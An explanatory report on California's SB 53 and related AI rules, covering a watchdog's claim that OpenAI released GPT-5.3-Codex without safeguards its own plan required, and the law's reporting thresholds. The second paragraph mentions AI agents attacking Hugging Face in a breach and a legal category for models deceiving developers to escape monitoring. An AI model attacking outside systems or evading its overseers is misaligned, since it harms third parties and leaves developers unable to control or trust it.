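SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to the plans they publish, it depends heavily on how clearly they write them. Only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its plan.

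The late amendments also mean that California law may not have required OpenAI to report its breach of Hugging Face in July, the clearest example so far of AI agents attacking a company. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a report whenever a developer lost control of a model and this damaged property. The signed version covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the breach probably did not qualify on that ground. It could still count as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but that category requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception.

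California's emergency services office must publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, and New York's law takes effect on January 1 of that year. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models, so no court has had to decide how to interpret the terms these laws leave open.
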